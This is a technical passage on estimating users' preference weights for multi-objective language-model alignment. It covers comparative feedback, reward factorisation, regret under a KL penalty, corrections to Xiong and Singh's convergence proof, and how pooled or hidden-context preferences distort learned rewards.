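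*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen et al., 2023) lets the size of a user's weight vector vary for this reason. The size affects how finely the user can tell policies apart, but it doesn't change which policy is best for her unless there is a KL penalty. With that penalty, if developers train on coefficients that they haven't rescaled to sum to one, κ multiplies the reward, which has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by κ. Users who answer more consistently would then get models that are further from the reference model, even if they want the same trade-off as less consistent users.

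### What behaviour reveals

A person can also show what she wants, for example by writing the reply herself. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from such demonstrations. If she always does what is best by her own weights, her demonstrations narrow them only to a region. In the earlier example with open, even and guarded policies, even is best for any helpfulness weight between 0.375 and 0.571. Someone who demonstrates the even policy could have any weight in that range, and more demonstrations wouldn't narrow it.

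Developers who only want to reproduce her behaviour don't need to narrow down her weights, because a policy with the same reward vector is worth the same to her under any weights. The uncertainty matters when the options change. Suppose a new policy scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.45 on harmlessness. It is better for her than the even policy if her helpfulness weight is above 0.43 and worse if it is below, and her past behaviour doesn't show which is the case.

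Demonstrations on different tasks narrow the range of possible weights. If a demonstrator explains how to pick a lock, where the switching point is about 0.45, but won't answer a question about household chemicals, where it is 0.7, her weight lies between the two. Ten prompts with random switching points would leave a range about 0.18 wide on average. If developers instead chose each prompt to halve the remaining range, ten prompts would leave a range less than 0.001 wide.

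A person's behaviour is more informative about her weights if she occasionally errs. Suppose she gives each response with probability proportional to exp(α·r/τ), where τ sets how erratic she is. How often she gives her second-best response then shows how close she thinks it is to the best. If her errors do follow this model, her weights are identifiable under the same conditions as with overall comparisons.

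Yang and colleagues contrast their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which they say works when the hidden preference is fixed and expert demonstrations are available. Their agent is first trained for every weighting. Given a new task with hidden weights, it searches for them in a few attempts, seeing only its total score. Each exact score gives a linear equation in the weights, so with m objectives, m − 1 attempts with sufficiently different reward vectors are enough to find them. But people can't supply such scores reliably. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies* points out that it is unnatural to express how much one likes a film as a number, and that people's ratings drift with their mood, while their comparisons are typically more stable.

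### Choosing the questions

If developers can decide what to ask, they need far fewer answers. Shao and colleagues consider a user who compares whole policies and reports a tie whenever their values to her differ by no more than ε. Their method finds her weights, up to scale, in four steps:

1. Train one policy for each objective alone, ask her to compare them, and keep her favourite as the benchmark.
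2. Add further policies whose reward vectors differ from the earlier ones in new directions. This step doesn't involve the user.
3. For each added policy, find a mixture of the benchmark and doing nothing that she can't distinguish from it. If she likes the added policy better than the benchmark, dilute that one instead.
4. Turn each tie into a linear equation, and solve the equations for the weights.

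Doing nothing scores zero on every objective, so following the benchmark with probability q and otherwise doing nothing is worth q times as much as the benchmark.

Suppose a user has a helpfulness weight of 0.55, the open policy has rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, and the guarded policy has rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. Open is worth 0.585 to her and guarded 0.46, so she picks open as the benchmark. In a binary search, she then compares guarded with mixtures that follow open with probability 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.8125 and 0.78125, and otherwise earn no reward. If ε is 0.01, she calls the last comparison a tie, because that mixture is worth 0.457, which is within 0.01 of guarded's value. The developers write a for her unknown weight and solve 0.78125 × (0.2 + 0.7a) = 0.9 − 0.8a, which gives 0.552. After six comparisons, their estimate is about 0.002 from her true weight.

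With k objectives, the method needs on the order of k log(k/ε) comparisons. For a version that ignores directions in which policies differ little, Shao and colleagues prove that the resulting policy loses at most on the order of k^(13/6) ε^(1/3) in value to the user. Because of the cube root, ε must fall by a factor of eight to halve the bound. Asking more questions doesn't reduce ε, which measures how small a difference the user can detect. It is not known whether the cube root is necessary. In the worked example the loss is zero, because 0.552 and 0.55 lead to the same policy.

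The method can estimate some weights badly without much harm. Shao and colleagues give an example with three policies whose values on three objectives are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, η), where η is tiny. The third objective hardly affects any of the user's answers, so the estimate of its weight may be far off. The method chose the third policy because no available policy does better in that direction, so the error can't lead to a much worse choice of policy. This no longer holds if developers reuse the estimate with a new set of policies that differ more on the third objective.

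People find it hard to compare whole policies. A single run can mislead, since a policy that alternates between good and terrible results might show a good one. A few random runs would usually miss rare disasters. Shao and colleagues prove that at most k + 1 runs, each with a suitable probability, have exactly the same average rewards as the full policy, and give an efficient way to find them. A traveller could then compare a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours the rest of the time with a subway ride that always takes an hour.

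For a chat assistant, Shao and colleagues suggest that doing nothing would mean giving no answer. An empty reply would then have to score zero on every objective, but a harmlessness reward would normally score it highly because it is harmless. Developers could measure every reward relative to the empty reply, but many useful answers would then have negative harmlessness scores, and the method assumes that rewards are non-negative.

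### Learning the objectives along with the weights

The methods so far take the objectives as given, whereas *reward factorisation* learns both the objectives and the weights from the same choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base rewards shared by everyone. The method fits the base rewards and all the users' weights together, using a dataset in which many users judge the same pairs of responses. For a new user, it keeps the base rewards fixed and estimates only that user's weights, by logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. *LoRe* (2025) also learns shared base rewards, then fits each new user's weights to a few examples.

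The factorisation isn't unique, so the weights lose some of their meaning. Suppose a user's reward is 0.8 times helpfulness plus 0.2 times harmlessness. Another fit might use the sum of the two rewards and their difference as its base rewards, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and would predict the same choices. The fitted weights are good enough for personalising responses, but nobody can tell from them how much this user values harmlessness.

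Some versions require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, but this doesn't fully remove the ambiguity. If every user's first weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7, two less extreme base rewards, with weights ranging from 0 to 1, would fit equally well.

Shenfeld and colleagues afterwards had GPT-4 label each base reward, using the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" closely resembled the traits they had built into their simulated users. This is encouraging, but researchers studying a real population have no such list of traits to check the labels against.

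Their method chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers. It tracks how much information those answers provide about every combination of base rewards, finds the combination with the least, and generates two responses that differ mainly along it. On simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Adding base rewards makes the model more flexible but leaves more weights to estimate from the same answers. With 40 answers per user, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement.

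Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of responses, which the method used to estimate their weights. They then compared 15 more pairs, each containing a response from GPT-4o and a version personalised with those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is good evidence that the whole procedure improved the responses, but weaker evidence that the estimated weights were right, because some of the rewriting might have pleased almost anyone. A version personalised with another volunteer's weights would have been a useful control.

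A separate test on PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to language models, compared the factorised rewards with instructions that participants had written for themselves. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. The win rate for the factorised rewards was 76.7% with five answers per user and 80.2% with ten. This result bears directly on whether to ask people for their preferences or infer them, although language models playing the users judged the responses.

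### When there are only a few answers

Developers often have to use whatever comparisons a user has already made. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that PRISM participants had only 5.7 conversations each on average. Suppose a user with a first weight of 0.8 makes six comparisons, each with gaps of 1 and −1. Fitting her weight to these alone gives a standard error of about 0.43, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

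The remedy is to combine the user's answers with information from other users, as with noisy slider settings. If true weights vary across users with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best estimate moves only about 5% of the way from the average across users towards the estimate from the six answers alone. Better questions, such as six near-ties at gaps of 2 and −8, reduce the standard error to 0.08 and move the best estimate about 60% of the way.

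Lee and colleagues build this borrowing into a neural network:

1. The network turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution over positions in a shared space of preferences.
2. It multiplies these distributions together, so that more precise comparisons count for more and the result narrows as comparisons accumulate.
3. It measures how far the result lies from each of several learned reference distributions, one per base reward, and gives more weight to the base rewards whose distributions are closer.

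The network needs no further training for a new user, because one pass through it produces her weights. Lee and colleagues report that, on three benchmarks, their method predicted the choices of both familiar and new users more accurately than every method they compared it with.

Despite the emphasis on uncertainty, the network ultimately outputs one weight vector per user. This may be enough, because developers who must commit to one policy for a weighted sum of objectives need only the average weights. The full distribution helps them decide whether to ask another question, and which one.

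The training loss is harder to justify as a measure of uncertainty, because it measures how mixed a user's preferences are rather than how well they are known. It reduces the influence of a comparison when the base rewards disagree about it and the user's weights are spread across them. Two users with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore get the same reduction, even if one is known for certain to value the two qualities equally and nothing is known about the other.

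### Weights that serve training

When a method produces weights that nobody stated, they can be mistaken for estimates of what people want. One check is whether the weights would change if people had chosen differently between the same responses.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* describes two methods. The first requires stated weights and keeps the ratio between them fixed. It multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model has extended the range of good trade-offs found so far. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model solved maths problems with weights that favoured accuracy over conciseness and clarity. The method raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened the solutions from 701 tokens to 619.

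The second method is for cases where nobody has stated any weights. During training, it uses the gradients of the objectives to work out which ones have the most room for improvement and shifts weight towards them, because models learn some objectives quickly and further training on those wastes effort. If a model soon learned to be concise, the method would presumably move weight away from conciseness, even if the eventual users cared about little else. These weights depend on how training is going and not on anyone's choices, so they aren't estimates of preferences.

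*Preference Orchestrator* is a less clear-cut case because it does use human choices. It trains a small network to predict weights from the prompt, on the grounds that users often can't say what balance a particular question needs. For each prompt in a preference dataset, it takes the response people preferred and scores it on every objective. It then converts each score r_i into a target weight proportional to exp(r_i/τ), so the objective with the highest score gets the most weight.

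This calculation ignores the rejected response, although what can be inferred about the weights from a choice depends on it. Suppose people prefer a response that scores 6 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness. If they rejected one that scores 3 and 10, they gave up one point of harmlessness for three of helpfulness, and a weighted sum fits that choice only if the helpfulness weight is above 0.25. If they rejected one that scores 9 and 8, they gave up three points of helpfulness for one of harmlessness, and the weight must be below 0.25. With τ = 2, *Preference Orchestrator* sets the target for helpfulness at 0.18 in both cases. Adding 3 to every helpfulness score would raise that target to 0.5 without changing anyone's choices or the reward differences that explain them.

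The network therefore predicts which qualities a good answer to a given prompt tends to have. That might make a sensible default, but it doesn't estimate how people trade those qualities off. Letting weights depend on the prompt is still reasonable. Yang and colleagues give the example of a virtual assistant whose user wants detail in a weather report but brevity in driving directions. A single weight vector would average these two preferences. Developers could estimate prompt-dependent weights by using the logistic model to fit the same kind of network to people's choices between responses. As usual, the comparisons would need to involve real trade-offs.

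*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies less on human choices. It trains a weight-predicting network and a language model together, and calculates the target weights from the reward scores of the model's own responses. If the model writes harmless but unhelpful replies to a prompt, the target weights for that prompt favour harmlessness. The network is also trained to favour weights that make the model's highest-scoring responses more probable, which Xu and colleagues describe as weights that are easy for the model to use. People's judgements enter only through the reward models, so once those are fixed, users' choices between responses do not affect the predicted weights.

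## How weight error enters a convergence guarantee

Developers who estimate the weights usually combine them with learned rewards, so a response's combined score can be wrong for two reasons. If r̂ stands for the learned rewards and r for the true ones, the error in the score splits exactly into two parts:

α̂·r̂ − α·r = α̂·(r̂ − r) + (α̂ − α)·r.

The term α̂·(r̂ − r) is reward error, which developers face even when they know the weights. The term (α̂ − α)·r is weight error, which is zero when α̂ = α.

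In the lock-picking example, the full answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, so it is worth 6 under equal weights. Suppose the developers estimate a helpfulness weight of 0.6, and their reward model scores the answer 8.5 for helpfulness. They compute 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.7. The total error is 0.7, of which 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 comes from reward error and 0.1 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 comes from weight error.

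Because the weights sum to one, reward error contributes no more than the worst error on any single objective, however many objectives there are. Weight error contributes at most B‖α̂ − α‖₁/2. The sum of these two limits bounds the total error, but often loosely, because errors in the weights can offset errors in the rewards.

### Estimated weights can correct a reward's scale

Suppose the reward model overstates every gap on the first objective by 20%. In the earlier example, where both true gaps were 1, this lowered the estimated weight from 0.8 to 0.73. The learned weighted gaps still differ by 0.727 × 1.2 − 0.273 = 0.6, as the true ones do. Maximum likelihood fits the weights to people's reports, so here the error in the weights offsets the error in the reward model.

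Developers who knew the true weight of 0.8 and used the same reward model would get 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.76. For a pair with true gaps of 1 and 2, the correct difference is 0.4, while the estimated weights give 0.33 and the true weights give 0.56. The estimated weights are closer here because the true weights apply to rewards on a different scale from the model's.

This correction works only if developers train the policy with the same reward model they used to estimate the weights. If they later switch to a more accurate one, the weight of 0.73 becomes a real error. Weights also can't correct mistakes that vary from response to response, such as a harmlessness model failing to detect breaches of privacy.

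### How regret falls as comparisons accumulate

With a KL penalty and a weighted sum of rewards, regret is roughly quadratic in the weight error. The expected regret after n comparisons can therefore be calculated from the sampling error of the estimated weights. This is a direct calculation, not a published theorem, and it assumes that the errors are small and the rewards are correct.

1. A weight error e = α̂ − α causes a regret of about eᵀCe/(2β). Here C is the covariance matrix of the rewards under the best policy, computed for each prompt and averaged over prompts.
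2. After n comparisons, the errors in the maximum likelihood estimate have a covariance matrix of about I⁻¹/n, where I is the information in one comparison.
3. Averaging the regret over these errors gives

expected regret ≈ tr(C I⁻¹) / (2βn).

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because the weights sum to one, only m − 1 of them can vary freely, so both matrices describe rewards measured relative to the last objective.

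With two objectives, C is the variance of r_1 − r_2. For the earlier prompt with two responses worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), this variance is 0.96 when the true first weight is 0.6 and β = 0.5. Each choice between the responses carries information of 0.99, so the expected regret after n choices is about 0.97/n, or about 0.01 after a hundred choices.

Adding a third objective, humour, shows why the type of data matters. If the two matrices are diagonal, the trace is the policy's variance divided by the data's information in each direction, summed over the two directions. The table uses β = 0.5 and 1,000 comparisons, and measures both directions relative to harmlessness.

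| Direction | Policy varies on both, data vary on both | Policy varies on both, data vary little on humour | Policy and data vary little on humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: variance / information | 1 / 0.25 | 1 / 0.25 | 1 / 0.25 |
| Humour: variance / information | 1 / 0.25 | 1 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| Expected regret | 0.008 | 0.104 | 0.008 |

In the middle column, people have rarely compared responses that differ in humour, so the weight on humour is uncertain. The policy can still choose between funny and serious responses, and it uses that weight to do so. Regret is 13 times as high as in the left column. In the right column, the weight is just as uncertain, but the policy's responses hardly differ in humour, so the uncertainty does little harm.

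Developers can match the data to the policy by asking people to compare the policy's own responses. If the two responses in each pair are independent samples from the best policy, the covariance of their reward differences is 2C. When people are close to evenly split on most pairs, the information is a quarter of that, C/2. The trace is then 2(m − 1), and

expected regret ≈ (m − 1)/(βn).

The scale of C cancels out. With five objectives, β = 0.1 and 1,000 comparisons, the expected regret is about 0.04. If people agree strongly about most pairs, each comparison carries less information and regret is higher.

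More comparisons of this kind do not remove reward error. If the reward and weight errors are independent and average zero, reward error adds about Var(α·(r̂ − r))/(2β) to the regret. A weighted reward error with a standard deviation of 0.1 across responses adds 0.05 at β = 0.1. With two objectives, a thousand comparisons of the policy's own responses reduce weight error's contribution to about 0.01, so these developers would do better to improve the reward models.

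### Xiong and Singh's algorithm with estimated weights

Developers can't sample from the best policy at the start, since they need the weights to find it. They can, however, collect data as the policy improves. Xiong and Singh do this in their Algorithm 4, which adds weight estimation to the projection method. Each round has six steps:

1. Estimate each objective's reward function from the comparisons collected so far.
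2. Use those rewards and people's reports of which objective stood out to estimate the weights by maximum likelihood.
3. Average this estimate with the weight estimates from earlier rounds.
4. Rebuild the target set using the averaged weights.
5. Project onto the new target set to get a direction, and use that direction as the linear weights for the next policy.
6. Collect people's judgements of new responses and add them to the data.

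The averaged estimate determines only the shape of the target set. As with known weights, the linear weights for the next policy come from the projection and can differ greatly from the estimate.

An error in the estimated weights can stop the algorithm from improving a policy that falls short of the target. Suppose the eager assistant has rewards of 8 and 3, the balanced one has 6 and 6, p = 0.5, the required level is 5.5 and the true weights are equal. Eager's aggregated value is then 5.2, so it lies outside the target set, about 0.39 from the nearest point inside. With an estimated helpfulness weight of 0.6, its value rises to 5.7 and it appears to meet the target. The projection step then does not move the policy away from eager, even though balanced, at 6, would meet the true target.

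### How far a weight error moves the target set

To turn a weight error into a loss, the proof first bounds how far the target set moves when the weights change. Xiong and Singh bound this distance by

(m^(3/2) B₁ / |p|) × ‖α − α′‖_∞,

where α and α′ are two weight vectors and ‖α − α′‖_∞ is the largest error in any one weight. B₁ can be read as an upper limit on the entries of the reward vectors involved. For p between 0 and 1, a short derivation gives the same constant.

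1. Take a vector z in the target set for α, so that Σ α_i z_i^p is at least c^p.
2. Replacing α with α′ lowers this sum by at most m B₁^p ‖α − α′‖_∞, because each z_i^p is at most B₁^p.
3. Adding t to every entry of z raises each z_i^p by at least p B₁^(p−1) t, provided that no entry goes above B₁.
4. Choosing t = m B₁‖α − α′‖_∞/p is therefore enough to bring the vector into the target set for α′. The vector has moved a distance of √m × t, which is the bound.

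In the example with the eager assistant, the bound with B₁ = 10 is 5.7, but the boundary of the target set moves by at most about 1 within the range of possible rewards.

The factor 1/|p| makes the bound much too large when p is close to zero. Suppose rewards go up to 10, the required level is 4, and the weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6). At p = 0.01 the bound is 283, but the set moves by only about 0.6. Near p = 0, every z_i^p is close to 1, so an increase in one weight almost cancels the matching decrease in the other. Step 2 doesn't account for this cancellation because it doesn't use the fact that both sets of weights sum to one. Unless some rewards are close to zero, a better proof should be able to avoid most of the bound's growth near p = 0.

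The proof in Appendix C of the paper does not hold for negative p because it relies on x^p being at most B^p for x between 0 and B. This is true for positive p, but for negative p the inequality reverses, and x^p grows without limit as x approaches zero.

The bound itself can fail. For example, let p = −1 and c = 1, and suppose the weights change from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.01). Under the original weights, a reward vector just above (1, 0) meets the target because the second objective has zero weight. Under the new weights, the nearest vector that meets the target is about (1.1, 0.1), roughly 0.14 away. If B₁ is 2, the bound allows a movement of only 0.057. When p is negative, a very low reward on any objective with a positive weight sharply lowers the aggregated value, even if the weight is tiny.

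Measuring errors relative to the true weights repairs the bound. Let ρ be the largest value of |α_i − α′_i|/α_i. For negative p, multiplying a vector in the original target set by (1 + ρ)^(1/|p|) brings it into the new one, and for small ρ this moves the vector by at most about √m B₁ρ/|p|. But an estimate of 0.02 for a true weight of 0.01 is then a 100% error, so a guarantee for negative p needs every weight to be above some minimum. Theorem 5.4 relies on the original bound, so without a condition of this kind its proof is sound only for positive p.

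Xiong and Singh also extend their framework to groups of users with different weights. If one policy must satisfy every group, its reward vector has to lie in all of their target sets. For p between 0 and 1, the derivation above still works, because adding the same amount to every objective moves the vector towards every group's target. The intersection of the sets therefore moves no further than the largest of the groups' individual bounds. But each group needs its own reports. If ten groups share 10,000 reports equally, the standard error of each group's weights is about 3.2 times what it would be if all 10,000 came from one group.

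### Why the rate of convergence survives

By Theorem 5.4, the policy's distance from the true target set approaches the smallest possible distance at a rate of 1/√T after T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Estimating the weights changes only the constant in front of this rate.

The proof in Appendix B.4 has three terms, (A), (C) and (D), that arise because the estimated target set is wrong or moves between rounds. A further term measures the distance between the true target set and the last estimate of it. All four are zero when the weights are known, because the target set is then correct from the start and never moves. The remaining error comes from learning the rewards and stopping after T rounds.

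If a policy is within 0.1 of the estimated set, and the estimated set is within 0.2 of the true one, then the policy is within 0.3 of the true set. If the weight error falls like 1/√T, its contribution to the bound does too.

Movement between rounds is harder to control, and a simplified calculation shows how it can spoil convergence. Suppose that some policy can reach each round's target set and that the rewards are correct. Let E_t be t times the distance from the average of the first t reward vectors to the current target set. With a fixed set, the projection method increases E_t² by at most mB² per round. After T rounds, the distance is therefore at most B√m/√T, which is the term for stopping early in the known-weight theorem. If the target set also moves by s_t in round t, the movements add at most

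(1/T) × (1·s_1 + 2·s_2 + … + T·s_T)

to the distance. Late movements count for more because the average by then includes many old policies, and one new policy can't shift it far.

This suggests a reason for averaging the weight estimates in step 3. In round t, the new data make up about 1/t of the total, so the latest estimate typically changes by an amount proportional to 1/t. Each term t·s_t then stays about the same size, so the bound on the contribution from movement never shrinks. The average of all the estimates changes by 1/t times the difference between the latest estimate and the previous average. If that difference shrinks like 1/√t, the average moves by only about 1/t^(3/2), and the contribution from movement falls like 1/√T. In round 100, for example, the latest estimate might move by 0.01 and the average by 0.001.

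(The bound adds up the sizes of the movements and ignores their directions. In practice, movements in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the algorithm might also work without averaging.)

Averaging makes the weights somewhat less accurate, because the poor estimates from early rounds remain in the average. If each estimate behaves like the mean of all the data so far, their average has a standard error about 41% larger than the latest estimate's. Developers could avoid this by averaging during the loop and using the latest estimate to check the finished policy.

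The 1/√T rate is slower than the 1/n in the earlier regret formula because it applies to distance from a target set, while regret measures lost value. Near the best policy for a weighted sum with a KL penalty, a small weight error has only a second-order effect on the policy's value. A target set moves in proportion to the weight error, so the distance to it usually does too. Faster weight estimates wouldn't improve the rate in Theorem 5.4, because the projection method alone contributes B√m/√T.

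### What the constant contains

Unlike the constant in the known-weight theorem, the constant in Theorem 5.4 also depends on 1/γ, on 1/|p|, and exponentially on 1/β. The 1/|p| appears because the target set moves, and γ comes from Assumption 5.3, which requires pairs of responses to differ by at least γ on average on every objective.

The assumption is necessary because reports provide little information about the weights when responses are alike, as the earlier figures for gaps of 0.1 showed. For small gaps, the weight error is proportional to 1/γ, so if γ is ten times smaller, developers need about a hundred times as many reports to keep the same error.

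The exponential dependence on 1/β comes from extending a guarantee for one policy's data to another policy's data. If two policies are trained from the same reference model, with the same β and with rewards between 0 and B, the probabilities they give a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2B/β). For a pair of responses, the factor is at most e^(4B/β). Multiplying the first policy's guarantee by this factor gives one for the second, and Xiong and Singh prove a bound of this form in Lemma D.2. With B = 1, the bound for a pair is about 3,000 at β = 0.5 and about 5.5 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.05.

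The number of sampled pairs actually needed can also grow exponentially as β falls, though from a much lower starting point. In the earlier example, a prompt has two responses worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true first weight is 0.6. As β falls, the trained policy gives the better response almost every time, so two samples from it are usually identical and people have nothing to compare. The table shows how many sampled pairs it takes to bring the standard error of the estimated weight down to β, which is roughly where the small-error formula for regret becomes useful.

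| β | Two samples from the trained policy differ | Pairs needed from the trained policy | Pairs needed from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% of the time | 8 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 3.5% of the time | 11,000 | 810 |
| 0.02 | 0.009% of the time | 28 million | 5,100 |

Developers can avoid most of this problem by sampling some of the pairs from the reference model, which produces each response half the time in this example. They could also deliberately generate pairs of different responses. The earlier formula favoured responses from the trained policy because the weights matter most where that policy varies, but it applies only once the estimate is good. Until then, developers also need pairs that the current policy would rarely produce.

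Setting the four weight-related terms in Theorem 5.4 to zero gives a fairer baseline for the effect of not knowing the weights than Theorem 5.1 does. Theorem 5.1 covers a fixed dataset, whereas in Theorem 5.4 the developers collect data as they train, so T governs both the amount of data and the number of projection steps. Some of the exponential dependence on 1/β may come from collecting data under changing policies, which developers would do even with known weights, so the difference between the two theorems should not be attributed to unknown weights alone.

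Several formulas also need correcting before anyone uses the theorem to calculate a number. The preprint's last listed revision (24 February 2025) still omits the logarithms from the weight estimator, the error mentioned earlier. Lemma D.2 states its factor as exp(4/β), but the proof gives exp(4B/β). The version with B must be right, because changing the units of the rewards rescales B and β together and shouldn't affect a ratio of probabilities. Equation (44), an intermediate step, also has a term of order Bd (where d is the number of reward features) that seems to be missing a division by T, since as written it would not shrink as T grows.

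These three slips look easy to repair and don't threaten the rate. The error for negative p is more serious because it changes the conditions under which the theorem holds. (The paper also appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, so anyone relying on these formulas should check them against that version.)

### When weight error adds only a constant

Not knowing the weights can matter much less in a simpler problem. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) studies a *multi-armed bandit*, in which a system repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options and learns from the results. The paper's example is a recommender that chooses among restaurants, each with separate rewards for qualities such as price, taste and service.

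There are K options, D objectives and T rounds. The user's preferences vary randomly from round to round around a fixed average, and the system's regret is the total value it loses, measured using that average. The preferences are non-negative and add up to at most δ, so they work like weights that don't have to sum to one.

| What the system knows about preferences | Total regret after T rounds |
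|---|---|
| It knows them in advance | O(Kδ log T) |
| It sees them after each choice | O(Kδ log T + KδD²) |
| It ignores them | Proportional to T, for some preferences |

Suppose a system chooses among the open, even and guarded policies for two users, one with a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. If it ignores their preferences and treats them alike, it must lose at least 0.15 per round on one of them. Always choosing the even policy, for instance, loses 0.16 per round for the first user and 0.14 for the second.

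Learning the preferences from feedback adds a term, KδD², that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Here too, an error in the estimated preferences matters only if it crosses a switching point and changes which option looks best. The chance of such an error falls exponentially as feedback accumulates, and the expected number of wrong choices it causes stays finite even if the system runs forever.

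These short formulas leave out how close the options are in value. In the full bound, each inferior option adds an extra term of D²‖Δ‖²δ²/η, where Δ is the difference between its reward vector and the best option's, and η is the resulting loss of value. For a user with a helpfulness weight of 0.55, the open policy is worth only 0.015 less than the even one. Ignoring constant factors, the extra term is then about 67, and learning the rewards adds another 67 × ln T.

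Always choosing the open policy would lose only 0.015 per round, so the bound isn't useful for this pair until about 53,000 rounds have passed. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't depend on these gaps.

The preferences are easy to learn in this setting because the system receives them after every round, whichever option it chose. Cao and colleagues therefore have the system explore only to learn about rewards. In Xiong and Singh's setting, by contrast, what developers learn about the weights depends on which responses they show people.

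Cao and colleagues also study *hidden preferences*, which are closer to that situation. The system receives a rating for each objective and an overall rating, as in a hotel survey, and has to infer the user's preferences from how the ratings relate. If it keeps recommending hotels with similar ratings, it learns little about how the user trades one quality against another.

The algorithm for hidden preferences estimates them by weighted least squares. Random changes in a user's preferences affect the overall rating more when the individual ratings are high, so the algorithm divides each observation's influence by the squared length of its rating vector. An observation with ratings of 0.3 and 0.1 therefore counts 8.5 times as much as one with ratings of 0.9 and 0.2.

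The algorithm also explores for two purposes, since trying an option can improve its estimate of that option's rewards or of the user's preferences. The paper describes the resulting regret as near-optimal. Xiong and Singh's Assumption 5.3 partly serves the same purpose by requiring that the responses differ enough on every objective, whereas this algorithm looks for informative options itself.

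## Guarantees when the weights cannot be estimated reliably

The 1/√T guarantee in Theorem 5.4 assumes that people name objectives as the model predicts, that everyone in a group shares the same weights, and that the list of objectives is complete. If any of these assumptions is false, the estimate can converge to the wrong weights, and more data won't correct the error.

### People who don't choose as the model predicts

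Suppose a user's true weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and every pair of responses has a gap of 1 on each objective. The naming model predicts she will name helpfulness 55% of the time. But harm is easier to notice, so she names harmlessness more often than its weight and gap predict. If this adds 0.4 to the exponent for harmlessness, she names helpfulness only 45% of the time, and the estimated weight for helpfulness converges to 0.4.

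In the earlier formula for regret under a KL penalty, e²Var(r_1 − r_2)/(2β), the average of the squared weight error e² is now the squared bias b² plus the sampling variance, so

expected regret ≈ (b² + 1/(nI)) × Var(r_1 − r_2)/(2β),

where n is the number of reports and I is the information in each. For the earlier prompt with two responses worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and β = 0.5, this comes to about 0.038 + 0.97/n. After 25 reports, the bias costs about as much as sampling error, and after a thousand it causes nearly all the regret. With almost no penalty, the floor rises to 0.2, the same loss as before for this error.

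The distance in Theorem 5.4 can also have a positive lower bound. In the earlier example, an estimated helpfulness weight of 0.6 made the eager assistant appear to meet a target that it missed by 0.39. If the estimate converges to 0.6, the algorithm can keep choosing that assistant indefinitely.

Varying the gaps can reveal some of these mistakes. With gaps of 4, the estimate for the user in the first example would be 0.55 instead of 0.4, and the disagreement shows that the model is wrong. Developers could then add an unknown for the extra tendency to name harm and estimate it along with the weights.

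But suppose she reacts to every harmlessness gap as if it were twice its true size. Her reports then follow coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8. A model that lets consistency vary between people fits these reports perfectly with weights of 0.43 and 0.57. No number of reports can distinguish a user who cares more about harmlessness from one who exaggerates differences in it.

### One estimate for people who disagree

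Suppose 70% of users give helpfulness a weight of 0.55 and the other 30% give it 0.1, for an average of 0.415. Developers pool the users' choices without recording who made them. In each pair of responses, one scores 1 point higher on helpfulness and the other scores 1 point higher on harmlessness.

If everyone chooses with the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the fitted weight is 0.42, close to the average weight. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, 70% of the choices go to the more helpful one. Under the logistic model, that share implies a strong preference, so the fitted weight is 0.92, although nobody's weight is above 0.55.

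An estimate of 0.92 selects the open policy over the even and guarded policies. The majority lose little, since they get 0.585 under the open policy and would get 0.6 under the even policy. The minority get 0.27, but would get 0.6 under the even policy and 0.82 under the guarded policy.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data. They prove that standard reward learning then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to another. (The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.)

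Borda count ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. In the paper's example, a college-admissions assistant learns from mostly well-off students, who prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that showing the information makes 80% of users worse off by one point and the others better off by ten (these numbers are invented). Showing it would then bring an average gain of 1.2 points per user, but would lose the vote by four to one.

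The learned ranking matches average utility if the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Differences in weights don't act this way, because their effect depends on the response. A user whose helpfulness weight is 0.1 above average values each response at 0.1 × (r_1 − r_2) more than the average user does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may not contain enough information to recover the average, so a better algorithm would not always help either. For example, if 60% of people prefer response A to response B by one point and 40% prefer B by one point, A is better on average. If the 40% instead prefer B by two points, B is better on average, but the votes are the same.

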